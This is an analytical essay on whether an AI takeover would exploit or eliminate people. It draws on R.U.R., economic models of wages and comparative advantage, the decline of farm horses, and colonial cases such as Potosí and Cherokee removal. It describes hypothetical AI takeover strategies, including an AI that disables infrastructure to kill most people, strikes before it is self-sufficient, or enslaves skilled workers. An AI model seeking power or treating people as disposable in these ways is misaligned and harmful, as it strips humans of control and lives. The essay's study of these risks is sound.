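# Whether an AI takeover would exploit people or eliminate them

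## The two motives and the terms of the question

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control over the world's future and people cannot take it back, whether or not anyone dies. Novelists and playwrights imagined such events long before computers could do much, and researchers and governments now treat them as a practical worry because of the rapid progress of AI in the 2020s. People who worry about a takeover disagree about what would follow. Some expect that whoever holds power, human or machine, would want people as workers. Others expect the AI to kill everyone. Still others expect people to die, or to live on without any say, because nothing powerful has a use for them. Much of the disagreement is about whether being useful would protect anybody, and for how long.

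### An old play and an older novel

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920 and published in English in 1923, is set in an island factory that makes artificial workers. The engineer who designed them left out every human trait that did not contribute to work. The factory sells the robots for $150 each. One robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food, so other manufacturers must buy robots or go out of business. Workers in America riot and smash the robots. Robots get firearms to use against the rioters, and governments then order more robots as soldiers. Ten years later, births have stopped, and a scientist at the factory explains that people are becoming superfluous.

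Then the robots revolt and issue a manifesto with orders to "kill all mankind", save the factories, railways and mines, and go back to work. The managers believe they can still bargain with the secret formula for making robots, but the general manager's wife burnt both copies that morning, hoping to close the factory. The robots storm the house and spare only the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands and can build for them. A year later they have dug a billion tons of coal but cannot make any new robots. Eight million have died, and the rest will be dead within twenty years. Alquist cannot help them because he never learned the science. In the last scene he finds two unusual robots who love each other, and sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

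So the same robots exterminate humanity and keep one human being for his labour, and they keep the wrong one. The play is not evidence of what real machines would do, and Čapek did not mean it as a forecast. He complained in *The Saturday Review* that critics dwelt on the robots when he was "much more interested in men" (Jerz, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*). For most of the story the robots have no wishes, and shareholders, generals and factory owners placing orders make human workers worthless.

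A still older and more hopeful view of machine rule appears in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which develops his article "Darwin among the Machines", published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. The novel describes a country that has destroyed its machinery, and it includes the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so. According to the treatise, an optimist might reply that even if machines come to rule, they will need people to feed, repair and build them, so they will treat people well, as a sensible farmer treats his animals. On this view, people need not worry as long as they remain useful to the machines.

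The whole argument depends on the condition in that last sentence, and the comparison with farm animals is less comforting than it sounds. A commenter on *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, points out that people depend on animals too, and keep them as livestock as a result.

### Four terms

*Exploitation* means keeping people alive and controlled because their work is worth more than their cost of keep, which is the food, land, energy and supervision they need to stay alive and working. The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, gives a modern version of Butler's thought. He imagines a not very bright AI that decides to turn humanity into its servants without telling them. It gets people to build power plants and chip factories and to dig up rare earth minerals, a job too messy for robots, while letting them believe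 the plan is theirs. Stock jokes that people are already doing all this, eagerly and at low cost.

*Elimination* means killing people or causing their extinction, either as a goal in itself or as a means to another. Stock describes one such scenario but does not expect it to happen. The AI waits a hundred years while people hand over transport, power and factories to it, then switches itself off. Within months 95% of the population is dead. After some years the AI restarts, hunts down the survivors and takes back its nearly undamaged machines.

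*Indifference* means giving people's survival no weight, so whether they live or die depends on what suits other goals. Stock compares people's position to that of hornets whose nest a person destroys without much thought. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* quotes the best-known statement of the idea, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. The post adds that the living world holds a lot of energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another.

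*Disempowerment* means that people lose influence over what happens to them while remaining alive. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, describes how this could happen without violence. People get what they want from the world by earning wages, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. If AI agents with different goals become better at all of these, people become less able to get what they want. For Grace, mass unemployment would be the most visible part of this wider loss of power. She thinks the loss could continue until people no longer have the resources to live, so she does not treat unemployment and extinction as separate worries.

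More than one of these four terms can apply to the same scenario. Elimination is something an actor does, disempowerment is a condition people end up in, and indifference is an attitude compatible with almost any treatment. An indifferent AI might put people to work this decade and kill them in the next because its other options had changed, even though its attitude toward them had not. Exploited people have nearly always lost their influence as well. It is therefore useful to ask which terms apply at each point in a scenario, and what would have to change for another to apply instead.

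### Owners and machines

Two actors could have these motives: the human owners who use AI (shareholders, governments, perhaps a single ruler) and AI systems with goals of their own. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not want it to have. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Most people who predict extinction have a misaligned superintelligence in mind.

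The owners of AI could harm people even without misalignment. Matthew Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, argues that AI working exactly as intended would slowly corrode democracy by strengthening an existing trend, the concentration of capital. Peter Frase goes further and describes a future he calls "exterminism". As Szetela explains in a review of Frase's book, the rich in this future live in automated enclaves surrounded by ecological ruin, and once they no longer depend on workers, they see the poor as "merely a danger and an inconvenience". Killing the poor then becomes easier than suppressing them forever. Frase's scenario requires scarcity as well as automation, and the New Statesman's reviewer describes exterminism as a combination of hierarchy and scarcity. Frase treats it as one of four possible futures and does not ask which is most likely.

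The same word describes very different prospects depending on who is acting:

| | Human owners who use AI | AI systems with goals of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | People work for wages or under force, and may also be the owners' customers | People do the jobs that machines cannot yet do |
| Elimination | The owners kill those they do not need and survive themselves | No human being need survive |
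| Indifference | Others may starve, but the owners still need air, water and farmland | Nothing on Earth need stay fit for human life |
| Disempowerment | A few people hold power over the rest | No person holds power |

Owners have bodies, so however little they care about everyone else, they need a planet on which humans can live. This gives other people some accidental protection that an AI's needs would not. Owners also have relatives, rivals and laws to reckon with, and they grow old. But they may have motives that an AI could lack, such as contempt or fear of revolt.

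Only the right-hand column strictly describes an AI takeover. The left-hand column matters because most of the historical evidence about unwanted workers concerns human rulers, and because people arguing about "those in power" often switch from one column to the other. A factory owner's reason for wanting workers may not be a reason for an AI. Owners also can't be sure of remaining in the left-hand column, since a person whose AI turns out to be misaligned may legally own it without controlling it.

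### Wanting something for itself

In the play, the robot Radius wants to be master over people and gives no purpose beyond that. The robots who come to Alquist a year later want him only for the formula. Philosophers and AI researchers call this second kind of goal instrumental, meaning that it is wanted only because it helps to achieve something else. Money is the usual example.

Control over the world could be an instrumental goal for very many different AI systems. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by the research group AI Impacts, explains that if you want things to go a certain way, you have reason to control anything that gives you leverage over them. An AI might therefore want power even if nobody built it to want power and it took no satisfaction in having it. But according to the essay, a goal that is easy to satisfy fully, or that concerns only the near future,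 may give an AI little reason to seize anything. The essay also questions whether markets and training favour the kind of goal-directedness that leads to a drive to control everything.

The distinction matters for both motives because an actor drops a means when a better one turns up. Someone who keeps workers only for their output will stop when a machine can produce the same output with fewer resources. Someone who kills only to remove an obstacle has no reason to kill when there is no obstacle, or when they would lose more than they gain by killing. Appeals to self-interest can work on either actor. They cannot work on someone who wants people dead for its own sake and accepts the losses that killing brings, and they are unnecessary with someone who values people for their own sake.

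### The two arguments under test

There are two arguments that self-interest would keep people alive. The first is that owners live off what people produce and buy, and dead people do neither, so owners want their workers alive.

The half of the argument about buying can seem stronger. The economist Bill Mitchell, in *AI is is fast becoming another control tool of capitalism*, explains that a firm's surplus is only latent profit until somebody buys the goods, and that workers are the vast majority of potential buyers. Douglas Rushkoff, in *When AIs become consumers*, recalls that even Henry Ford understood that his workers had to earn enough to buy a Ford car. If nobody had a job, firms would need other customers, and Rushkoff's title suggests that these might be AI systems.

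This argument is reassuring about a takeover only if several things that are easy to take for granted today remain true. Most people's work, not just that of a skilled few, would have to stay worth more than it costs to keep them alive, even after machines could do the same work. Children, the very old and the seriously ill produce little now, so an argument from output does not cover them. Customers would also need an income. An owner who gives people money to buy his goods is giving the goods away, which he might do from kindness or fear but not for profit. The argument would also have to hold for AI systems, which might have no interest in profit. Even then, it would show only that people would be kept alive, as slaveholders kept people alive for their labor.

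The second argument is that machines wear out and people repair and replace them, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working as well. Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI does not pose an existential risk to humanity* (2023) contrasts living cells, which evolved to feed and copy themselves, with machines, which people have to "spoon feed" with energy and which would otherwise decay like any lifeless matter. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* (TAI stands for transformative artificial intelligence) applies the point to the scenario in which everyone on Earth drops dead in the same second. People run the power grid and make the chips, and much of what they know exists only in their heads. An AI could try to learn all this first, but it would have to practise to be sure of its skills, and people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one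 lying about its goals.

Few dispute that machines depend on people today, but here too, this dependence alone does not show that an AI would keep people alive. The commenter on *The AI Apocalypse Myth* grants that killing all humans would probably be suicide for an AI now, but replies that this will stop being true once AI-controlled machines can maintain and extend the mines, factories and power plants that support them. A commenter on *AI alignment would a lazy self preservation instinct be* argues that an AI could strike before it has its own chip factories, as long as it is confident of getting them before its existing chips fail. The argument from dependence therefore holds only if the gap between striking and becoming self-sufficient would be too long or too uncertain for the AI to risk.

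The AI must also know that it depends on people, and care about that. The managers in Čapek's play planned to sail away with the formula and dictate terms within a month, once the robots found out that they could not make themselves. The robots attacked before they found out. AI Impacts concedes that an AI without long-term goals might not mind dooming itself, just as some human murderers kill themselves along with their victims, although such an AI would also have less reason to seize the world.

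The outcome also depends on how many people the machines would need and on what terms. An AI could keep the crews of some power plants and chip factories alive while nearly everyone else died. AI Impacts also allows that an AI might enslave or persuade people with the necessary skills until it had learnt them, and answers only that winning over so many people, spread across the world, would be much harder than winning over a small group. If an AI did this, its need for maintenance would be a reason to exploit people for as long as the need lasted.

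## Horses after the motor vehicle and the value of human labour

Karl Marx's account of profit is the best-known theoretical support for the claim that capital owners want workers alive. According to *Capital*, a worker sells his capacity to work for a wage that roughly covers what he and his family need to live. He produces goods worth as much as the wage in part of the working day, and the employer keeps what he produces in the rest. Marx calls the value of this extra output surplus value and treats it as the source of all profit. In his account, a machine adds to the product only the value it loses through wear, so an employer who killed his workers would lose his source of profit even if machines replaced them.

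Even the unemployed have a function in Marx's theory. He calls them the reserve army of labour, because their competition holds wages down and employers can hire them when business picks up. The sociologist Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era*, applies the idea to AI and argues that very high unemployment is unlikely under capitalism, because displaced workers become so cheap that firms have less reason to buy expensive robots. Liu contrasts Marx with the economist David Ricardo, who thought the danger of high unemployment much greater. Ricardo separated a country's gross income, which includes wages, from its net income, which includes only profits and rent. A new machine can raise net income while gross income falls, and the people who decide whether to buy the machine live on net income.

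Marx's theory gives workers less protection than it seems to. In his theory, capitalists as a class depend on labour, but a single firm gains by replacing its workers before its competitors do, and Marx expected firms to do this. Most economists today also reject the premise that only human labour creates profit, and expect a machine to earn whatever it adds to output. Workers can undercut robots only while they can feed themselves on what they earn. An owner who cares only about profit will keep a worker as long as the work is worth more than the cost of supporting the worker, including what the land and energy needed for that support could earn in another use.

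### The American horse

Draught animals did most of the heavy work on American farms at the start of the twentieth century. Marx classed such animals with tools, but farmers fed them for the same reason that employers pay wages: the work was worth more than the feed. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives the number of horses and mules in the country:

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) |
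|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |

The number of tractors on farms rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026). By 1954, tractors outnumbered horses and mules.

When motor vehicles arrived, anyone judging by the previous century would have expected horses to remain in demand. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on LessWrong, describes earlier fears that horses would lose their work. A horse towing a barge could move 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart, so some people predicted that canals would make most carriers' horses redundant. But cheap transport brought so much more freight that demand for horses held up. Railways did wipe out long-distance coaches, with the number running daily between Liverpool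 and Manchester falling from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Petrol engines replaced horses in nearly every job, but this took decades. Early tractors were huge and could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops. The first general-purpose tractor that could do both appeared in 1924. Olmstead and Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, describe a long stage in which farms used both horses and tractors. A 1915 tractor sales booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. The government economist Csorba found in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959) that by 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year. Csorba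 also cites a 1943 study from the South in which using a tractor instead of mules cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half.

Horses declined even though they became cheaper to feed and could still plough as much as ever. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. In the comments under the LessWrong essay, its author suggests that the other costs of keeping a horse were decisive, since the tractor did not make the stable, the vet or the farmer's own time any cheaper. The economics writer Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, adds the price of land for stables in towns. The essay's author concedes that this weakens the comparison with people, since AI might lower the cost of living more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping a horse.

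Most of the horses and mules did not go to the slaughterhouse either. Csorba's figures show that federally inspected plants killed about 19,000 of them for animal food in 1940, equal to 6% of that year's fall in numbers. The share had risen to 49% by 1956. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, so much of the decline must have come from farmers who let those animals die and did not breed replacements. The population fell by 88% in 45 years mostly because owners no longer needed the animals, which is closer to indifference than to elimination.

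Numbers later recovered, and a horse industry survey counted 9.2 million horses in 2003. Kilby warns that the government counts had missed many recreational horses, so the real low point was probably higher than the table shows. Most of the horses in the 2003 survey were companions or riding animals, which people keep because they are fond of them. An AI could conceivably keep people for a similar reason, but that is a different argument from the one about labour.

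### Why people might fare better

Farm workers went through the same mechanisation as farm horses, with a very different result. The number of people working on American farms fell from about 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later, according to the economic historians Steckel and White, while the country's population more than tripled. Unlike the horses, the people who left farming were able to learn other trades.

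The essay *What about the horses* builds on this difference to argue against the comparison. People use technology, so new inventions raise their output, whereas the invention of the aeroplane did not make horses pull harder. People also own the machines and spend part of the proceeds on things that other people make or do. And AI's advantage over people varies from task to task. If one AI can do the work of 1,000 programmers but of only two economists, hiring another human economist frees AI for programming, where it is worth far more.

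The essay holds that engines, by contrast, were better than horses by about the same factor at every job, so horses had nothing to specialise in. The history of the tractor makes this doubtful. For years tractors were good at ploughing and useless for weeding, which gave horses a few more decades of work but didn't change the outcome. One commenter on the essay suggests that horses still lost out because, wherever an engine was even slightly better, manufacturers could produce more engines much faster than breeders could produce horses. The same commenter estimates that producing a new human worker takes some 20 years and $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes 20 minutes. The economist Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, accepts that any cost advantage would lead firms to use AI for everything if AI were a perfect substitute for human labour, but he objects that people who use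 the argument assume AI will become one.

Votes and property protect people even if their work is worth nothing, by letting them block a law or draw an income. Smith expects most governments to restrict AI's use of energy, or tax its owners, rather than let their citizens starve. That seems reasonable in a democracy where the owners of AI are ordinary rich people. It would not apply after an AI takeover, because nobody could enforce an election result or property rights against the AI.

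### What trade does and does not protect

Economists who doubt that machines could make people worthless usually appeal to comparative advantage, the basis of Ricardo's theory of trade. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making it means giving up less of other goods than it would for anyone else, even if that producer is worse at making everything.

Suppose that an AI can make 100 computer chips or 50 meals in an hour, and that a person can make 1 chip or 2 meals. The AI is better at both. But it gives up 2 chips for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only half a chip. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in meals, and both sides gain if they trade a meal for anything between half a chip and 2 chips. Say they settle on 1 chip. In an hour the person cooks 2 meals, keeps one and trades the other for a chip. Working alone, he could have had a meal and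 only half a chip. The AI's owner gets a meal for 1 chip instead of giving up 2 to make it, so he is 1 chip better off.

The person would keep his comparative advantage even if the AI became a million times better at making both goods. This is why the argument impresses people. But the example has so far treated him as if he cost nothing to keep. Now suppose that the land and energy that support him could instead run machines that make 10 meals an hour, after covering the cost of the machines. Counting a meal as 2 chips, because that is what the AI gives up to make one, the owner has these choices:

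| What the owner does | Gain per hour |
|---|---|
| Buys one meal from the person for 1 chip | 1 chip |
| Takes both meals and pays nothing | 4 chips |
| Uses the person's land and energy for machines | 20 chips |

The owner loses 1 chip an hour by ending the trade but gains 20. Enslaving the person would not save him either, because even a slave who never ate would bring in only 4 chips. The owner would prefer trade only if machines on that land made less than half a meal an hour. So the person's position depends on how well machines could use the resources he lives on, which the textbook version of the example leaves out.

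What happens to the person depends just as much on who owns the land. If he owns it and the law protects him, the AI's owner must rent it from him and would pay up to 10 meals an hour. The person could then stop cooking and live better than before. If he is a tenant, he earns only 2 meals an hour, while his landlord can get up to 10 from the AI's owner, so he loses his home even though no one wishes him harm. If the AI's owner can seize the land, the AI's owner doesn't have to pay rent to anyone.

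Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the central point of this example in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The essay is mainly about what a superintelligence would give up by leaving Earth some sunlight, but it also discusses Ricardo's argument that two countries both gain from trade even if one is more productive in every way. Yudkowsky accepts this but objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. "It's not always profitable to pay horses enough hay for them to live on," he writes. He also gives the example of Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

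*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply on LessWrong, agrees that trade would not protect people from a superintelligence but gives a different reason. In Ricardo's example, England needs 220 hours to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. If each specialises, they can make more between them, and both end up better off than they would be alone. That comparison makes sense only if each country is free to refuse the trade and live by itself. If the dictator of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have wanted an efficient division of labour between the two countries, but what the Portuguese got out of it would have depended on him. Horses never had the freedom to refuse, so on this view Ricardo's theory never applied to them, rather than failing in their case.

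The correction seems right, and it further weakens the appeal to trade. The reply also points out that a conqueror may take both the land and the labour, which Yudkowsky doesn't consider. For an AI, this would mean exploiting people. But forced labour still has to be worth more than the other uses of the resources that keep the labourers alive, and in the example of the cook it is worth far less.

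Smith argues from comparative advantage that people could keep well-paid work however good AI becomes, provided that something limits AI without limiting people. Computing power is such a limit, because it is scarce and people do not need any to do their jobs. Suppose that a human doctor produces $200 of value in a one-hour appointment. A given amount of computing power would produce $1,000 by doing the same appointment, but $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. It then pays to use the computing power for engineering and leave the appointment to the doctor. Energy and land are different, because people need them too. Smith accepts that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford food, and when he reposted the article in 2026, he described it as a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres may use.

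In the cook's example, Smith's point is that the cook's land is worth little to an owner who cannot get more chips to run on it. This argument has some merit. Smith cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and spare farmland would not change that. But the limit on chips has been easing quickly. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

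Comparative advantage also does not determine what anyone earns. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that it only shows which producer should do which task to get the most output. The essay points out that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, even though everybody has a comparative advantage in something.

### Two models of wages

To say something about wages, economists need a model of production. Matthew Barnett uses a standard one in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means a technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. Output Y depends on labour L, capital K and the level of technology A:

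Y = A × L^a × K^b

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker adds to output, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Since a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so more labour lowers wages. Barnett treats AGI as an enormous increase in L. For example, if a and b are both one half, and AGI multiplies labour by 100 while nothing else changes, wages fall to a tenth of their former level. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages return to that level.

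Land is a more lasting problem, since investment cannot produce much more of it. If land has an exponent of 0.2, and labour and capital together have 0.8, then a hundredfold increase in both labour and capital on the same land would cut wages to about 40% of their earlier level. Technology would have to improve by a factor of 2.5 to keep wages level. Barnett thinks technology may well keep ahead for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. He does not expect this to last, because even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

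In an economy of human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because people starve, labour becomes scarce and wages recover. Once AI can do the same work, the supply of labour no longer shrinks when people die, so wages can fall as low as the cost of running an AI. A commenter on *What about the horses* compares the human body's need for energy to a minimum wage of about 100 watts, and asks what happens once a better worker runs on 10. Barnett guesses a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100. The model does not produce these figures, and he allows for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer them.

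Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion about wages. He also assumes that computers can eventually do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, does not. In his model the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Where all work is automated, output takes a simple form:

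Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the stock of computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate all human work, and A is now the output from one unit of computing. People and computers now add to the same total instead of multiplying each other's output. A worker earns the value of the computing power that their work saves, which is more than zero because that computing power has other uses. But as Q grows without limit and H does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together might one day perform 10^54.

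Wages as a whole nevertheless end up at least as high as before AGI. Restrepo argues that some workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they earned less in the new economy than they could in the zone, moving them there would raise total output, which cannot happen in an economy that is already efficient.

But the zone needs land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the economy relies on other scarce resources, since the zone would have to compete with AGI for them. This is the cook's problem again, and it accounts for much of the disagreement with Barnett. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined total of wages and returns to land would still rise, and that people own the land. His model also treats the supply of human skill as fixed, so low wages can't cause deaths in it.

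Barnett too thinks that people could prosper without wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will probably make most people much richer even as wages collapse, because people have other sources of income, such as investments. They write on behalf of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, so they have an interest in predicting a good outcome. Their reasoning is sound for people who own assets that their government protects. People without savings would need a share of other people's income, and in an AI takeover no court could enforce even shareholders' claims.

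### Bottlenecks that remain human

Both models describe an economy in which machines can do everything. Until machines reach that point, jobs that only people can do might hold back the whole economy, and the people who do them could demand very high pay. As of 2026, economists are still debating how long this might last.

Davidson and colleagues calculate that if AI automated just 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research, growth could become explosive, because AI would help to produce the chips and software for more AI. They assume, however, that plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. They acknowledge, citing a 2026 paper by Jones and Tonetti, that without this assumption, adding more AI workers helps less and less because the tasks still done by humans limit output. They argue that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast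 enough.

Such bottlenecks help wages while they last. In an extreme scenario from Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, and wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in all other occupations grow faster than they would have without it. Plumbers, for example, do well at least until robots can do plumbing.

According to Restrepo, when technical progress sets the pace of automation, workers whose tasks computers cannot yet do earn a large premium, and they lose it abruptly once a computer can do the last of those tasks. The premium also gives firms a reason to automate those tasks, since they gain most by automating the most expensive human work. Only people who can do the remaining tasks earn the premium. If the last indispensable job were repairing chip-making machines, it might make thousands of technicians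 rich without helping taxi drivers.

Wages could hold up for longer if technology that makes workers more productive kept improving as fast as technology that replaces them. *Learning more from horse employment history* uses a simple model in which human wages survive if the two kinds of technology grow in the right proportion, but collapse if tools for people improve by 1 or 2% a year while full automation improves by 10% or more. In an online discussion comparing Barnett's argument with the economist Trammell's, someone replying to Barnett worries that owners may move their capital from equipment that helps workers to equipment that doesn't need them.

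Some work may remain because customers want a person to do it. *What will remain for people to do* calls such cases "preference limits" on automation. Horses still have jobs of this sort, in racing and pony rides, but far fewer jobs than they had in 1915. For people, such jobs require customers who care whether a human does the work and who have money to spend.

### Selling machines to machines

A single firm has little reason to keep people alive as customers. A car maker that pays a redundant worker $50,000 a year gets back only what the worker spends on its cars, minus the cost of the steel in them. Each firm would do better if it stopped paying such wages while other firms continued. Owners could solve this problem together, or a government could solve it through taxes and benefits, but people would then depend for their income on a political decision rather than on their work.

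The buyers also need not be people. A mine could sell ore to a chip factory, which sells chips to a robot maker, which sells robots to the mine. Every firm then has a customer, and if the three together produce more than they use up, all of them can grow. Economists would record most of their output as investment. Rushkoff imagines a version in which AI agents earn digital currency for their work and spend it on energy, memory and processing power. In Restrepo's model, total output grows at the same rate as computing power, while workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Davidson and colleagues describe the same loop, with the economy reinvesting its output in more computing power.

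Most firms today build factories because they expect to sell something to consumers eventually, so a sudden fall in wages could well cause a slump that ruined many owners of AI. But an economy can have few final consumers. Ricardo thought that rich people might re-employ displaced workers by spending their larger profits on servants, or that wars might absorb them. An owner of AI today might instead spend the profits on a private space programme. An AI that bought more computers for its own purposes would itself be the final customer. Restrepo lists feeding and sheltering people among his possible examples of bottleneck work, which makes sense if the economy exists to supply people, but the mathematics does not require that it does.

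An economy can grow by selling machines to machines if someone or something with purchasing power wants them and there is enough ore and energy to make them. Rushkoff sees a hopeful side to this. If the owners of AI no longer need anyone else as workers or customers, he suggests, everyone else could go back to making and trading things among themselves, much as an enslaved population might after its owners had let it go. That would be a zone without AGI of the kind Restrepo describes, and it would have the same weakness, because Rushkoff expects the AI economy would still compete with people for energy.

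## Colonies and oil states: how rulers treat people whose work they do not need

Rushkoff hopes that unneeded people could go back to producing for one another, but they would need somewhere to do it. European colonists repeatedly met people who already supported themselves this way, and the colonists wanted either their work or the land they lived on. The historian Patrick Wolfe built a theory of colonialism on the difference between wanting people's work and wanting their land.

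According to the theory, colonisers who live off native labour have a reason to keep native society going, while settlers who want the land do not. E-IR, a website on international relations, applies this to Aboriginal Australians and explains that settlers try to establish their own claim to the land because they mean to stay. Wolfe called the resulting pressure a "logic of elimination".

Wolfe used "elimination" to mean more than killing. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), he accepts that the logic of elimination has led to genocide but argues that the two are different. Settlers try to dissolve native society and build their own in its place, and they can do this without killing every native. In an interview, The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism?*, he counts assimilation as another way of getting rid of natives, because it turns them into settlers.

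### Silver at Potosí

The Spanish wanted labour for the silver mines at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia. In 1573 the viceroy set up a forced labour system, the *mita*, which required more than 200 communities to send one-seventh of their adult men to the mines every year (Carpio and Guerrero, 2021, *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse?*). The first draft brought 13,400 men to Potosí, more than 4,000 metres above sea level. Drafted men earned between a third and a half of an ordinary labourer's wage. MIT News puts the draft for Potosí and the mercury mines at Huancavelica at 3% of all adult men in Peru in any given year. The *mita* lasted until 1812.

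The Spanish needed these men, and a great many died or ran away. Historians who compare colonial population counts estimate that the number of men in the drafted area fell by 45% to 80%. But the counts are poor evidence, because local officials hid people from the state to use their labour themselves. Epidemics were also killing people all over South America.

Carpio and Guerrero use surnames instead of the unreliable population counts. Native Peruvians had no surnames until the Spanish baptised them after the conquest of 1532. A surname passes from father to child, and it disappears from a district if everyone who could pass it on dies childless or leaves. Later population growth does not bring it back. Carpio and Guerrero used the 2011 electoral roll to compare districts just inside and just outside the old *mita* boundary, on a stretch where the altitude is the same on both sides. The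 districts inside had about 37% fewer surnames. Families whose surnames survived had probably lost people too, so Carpio and Guerrero treat this figure as a minimum for the fall in population.

The method cannot separate deaths from flight, and a man could escape the draft by leaving his home community for good. Researchers also disagree somewhat about how long the damage lasted. Researchers writing on the blog Broadstreet found that Peruvian communities under forced labour lost more people at first but recovered before independence, while Carpio and Guerrero still find fewer people in the *mita* districts today. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) estimates that the *mita* lowers household consumption in those districts by around 25% even now, and that it has raised the share of children with stunted growth by about 6 percentage points.

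Mine owners wore out workers they needed because they lost very little when they lost one. Villages raised each new man at their own expense, and the state delivered replacements every year.

King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo Free State in much the same way from 1885 to 1908. His agents needed villagers to gather wild rubber, and soldiers held women hostage until the men brought in their quota. Men who spent their days gathering rubber could not grow food, and hunger and disease killed far more people than bullets did. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the loss range from about one million to more than ten million.

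Exploitation therefore protects a worker only as far as he is hard to replace. An AI that needed human technicians for five years would have a reason to keep enough of them working for that long, but no reason to care what condition they were in afterward.

### Cotton land in Georgia

In North America, the same colonists wanted Native Americans' land and Africans' labour. Wolfe points out in the interview that taking the land and enslaving Africans went together.

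The Cherokees of Georgia were farmers, and a few of them owned plantations and slaves. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which authorised the president to exchange native nations' land for land west of the Mississippi. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia gave the land away by lottery that year. In 1838 soldiers began rounding up the Cherokees who had stayed. About 16,000 Cherokees went west in all, and by the usual estimate 4,000 of them died in the camps or on the journey. Across the South, cotton planters brought enslaved workers onto land that native nations had lost. The census counted about 2 million enslaved people in the United States in 1830 and nearly 4 million in 1860.

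The Cherokees could support themselves by their work, but this did not help them, because the settlers could earn more from the land with other people working on it. They were like the cook whose land would feed more machines than he could feed people. A court ruled in their favour, but nobody enforced the ruling. The government wanted to remove them rather than kill them, but did little to keep them alive on the journey, which is closer to indifference than to a plan of extermination.

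The enslaved population of the South grew while that of the *mita* districts shrank, probably in large part because workers in the South cost more to replace. Congress had banned the import of slaves from 1808, so a planter who worked a man to death had to buy another at a high price. The planter also owned any children his slaves had, which gave him a further reason to keep his slaves alive but no reason to free them.

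An AI with robots would resemble the planters more than the Spanish at Potosí, because it would bring its own workforce and need only space for it.

### When force pays

Employers who want labour can hire it or compel it. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, explains their choice by how much land is available per worker. Where good land is free, a peasant can farm for himself and keep everything he grows. Nobody can hire him for less than that, and an employer who pays that much has nothing left over. Landowners who do not work can live off such peasants only if the government stops the peasants from leaving. Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and idle landowners cannot all exist together, although any two of them can.

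His main example is Russia. From the late fifteenth century the government in Moscow fought long wars and paid its soldiers in land, which was worth little without peasants to farm it. Conquests along the Volga after 1552 opened up better soil, and many peasants left for it. Landowners competed for those who remained, and over the next century the government gradually abolished the peasants' right to move, turning free peasants into serfs.

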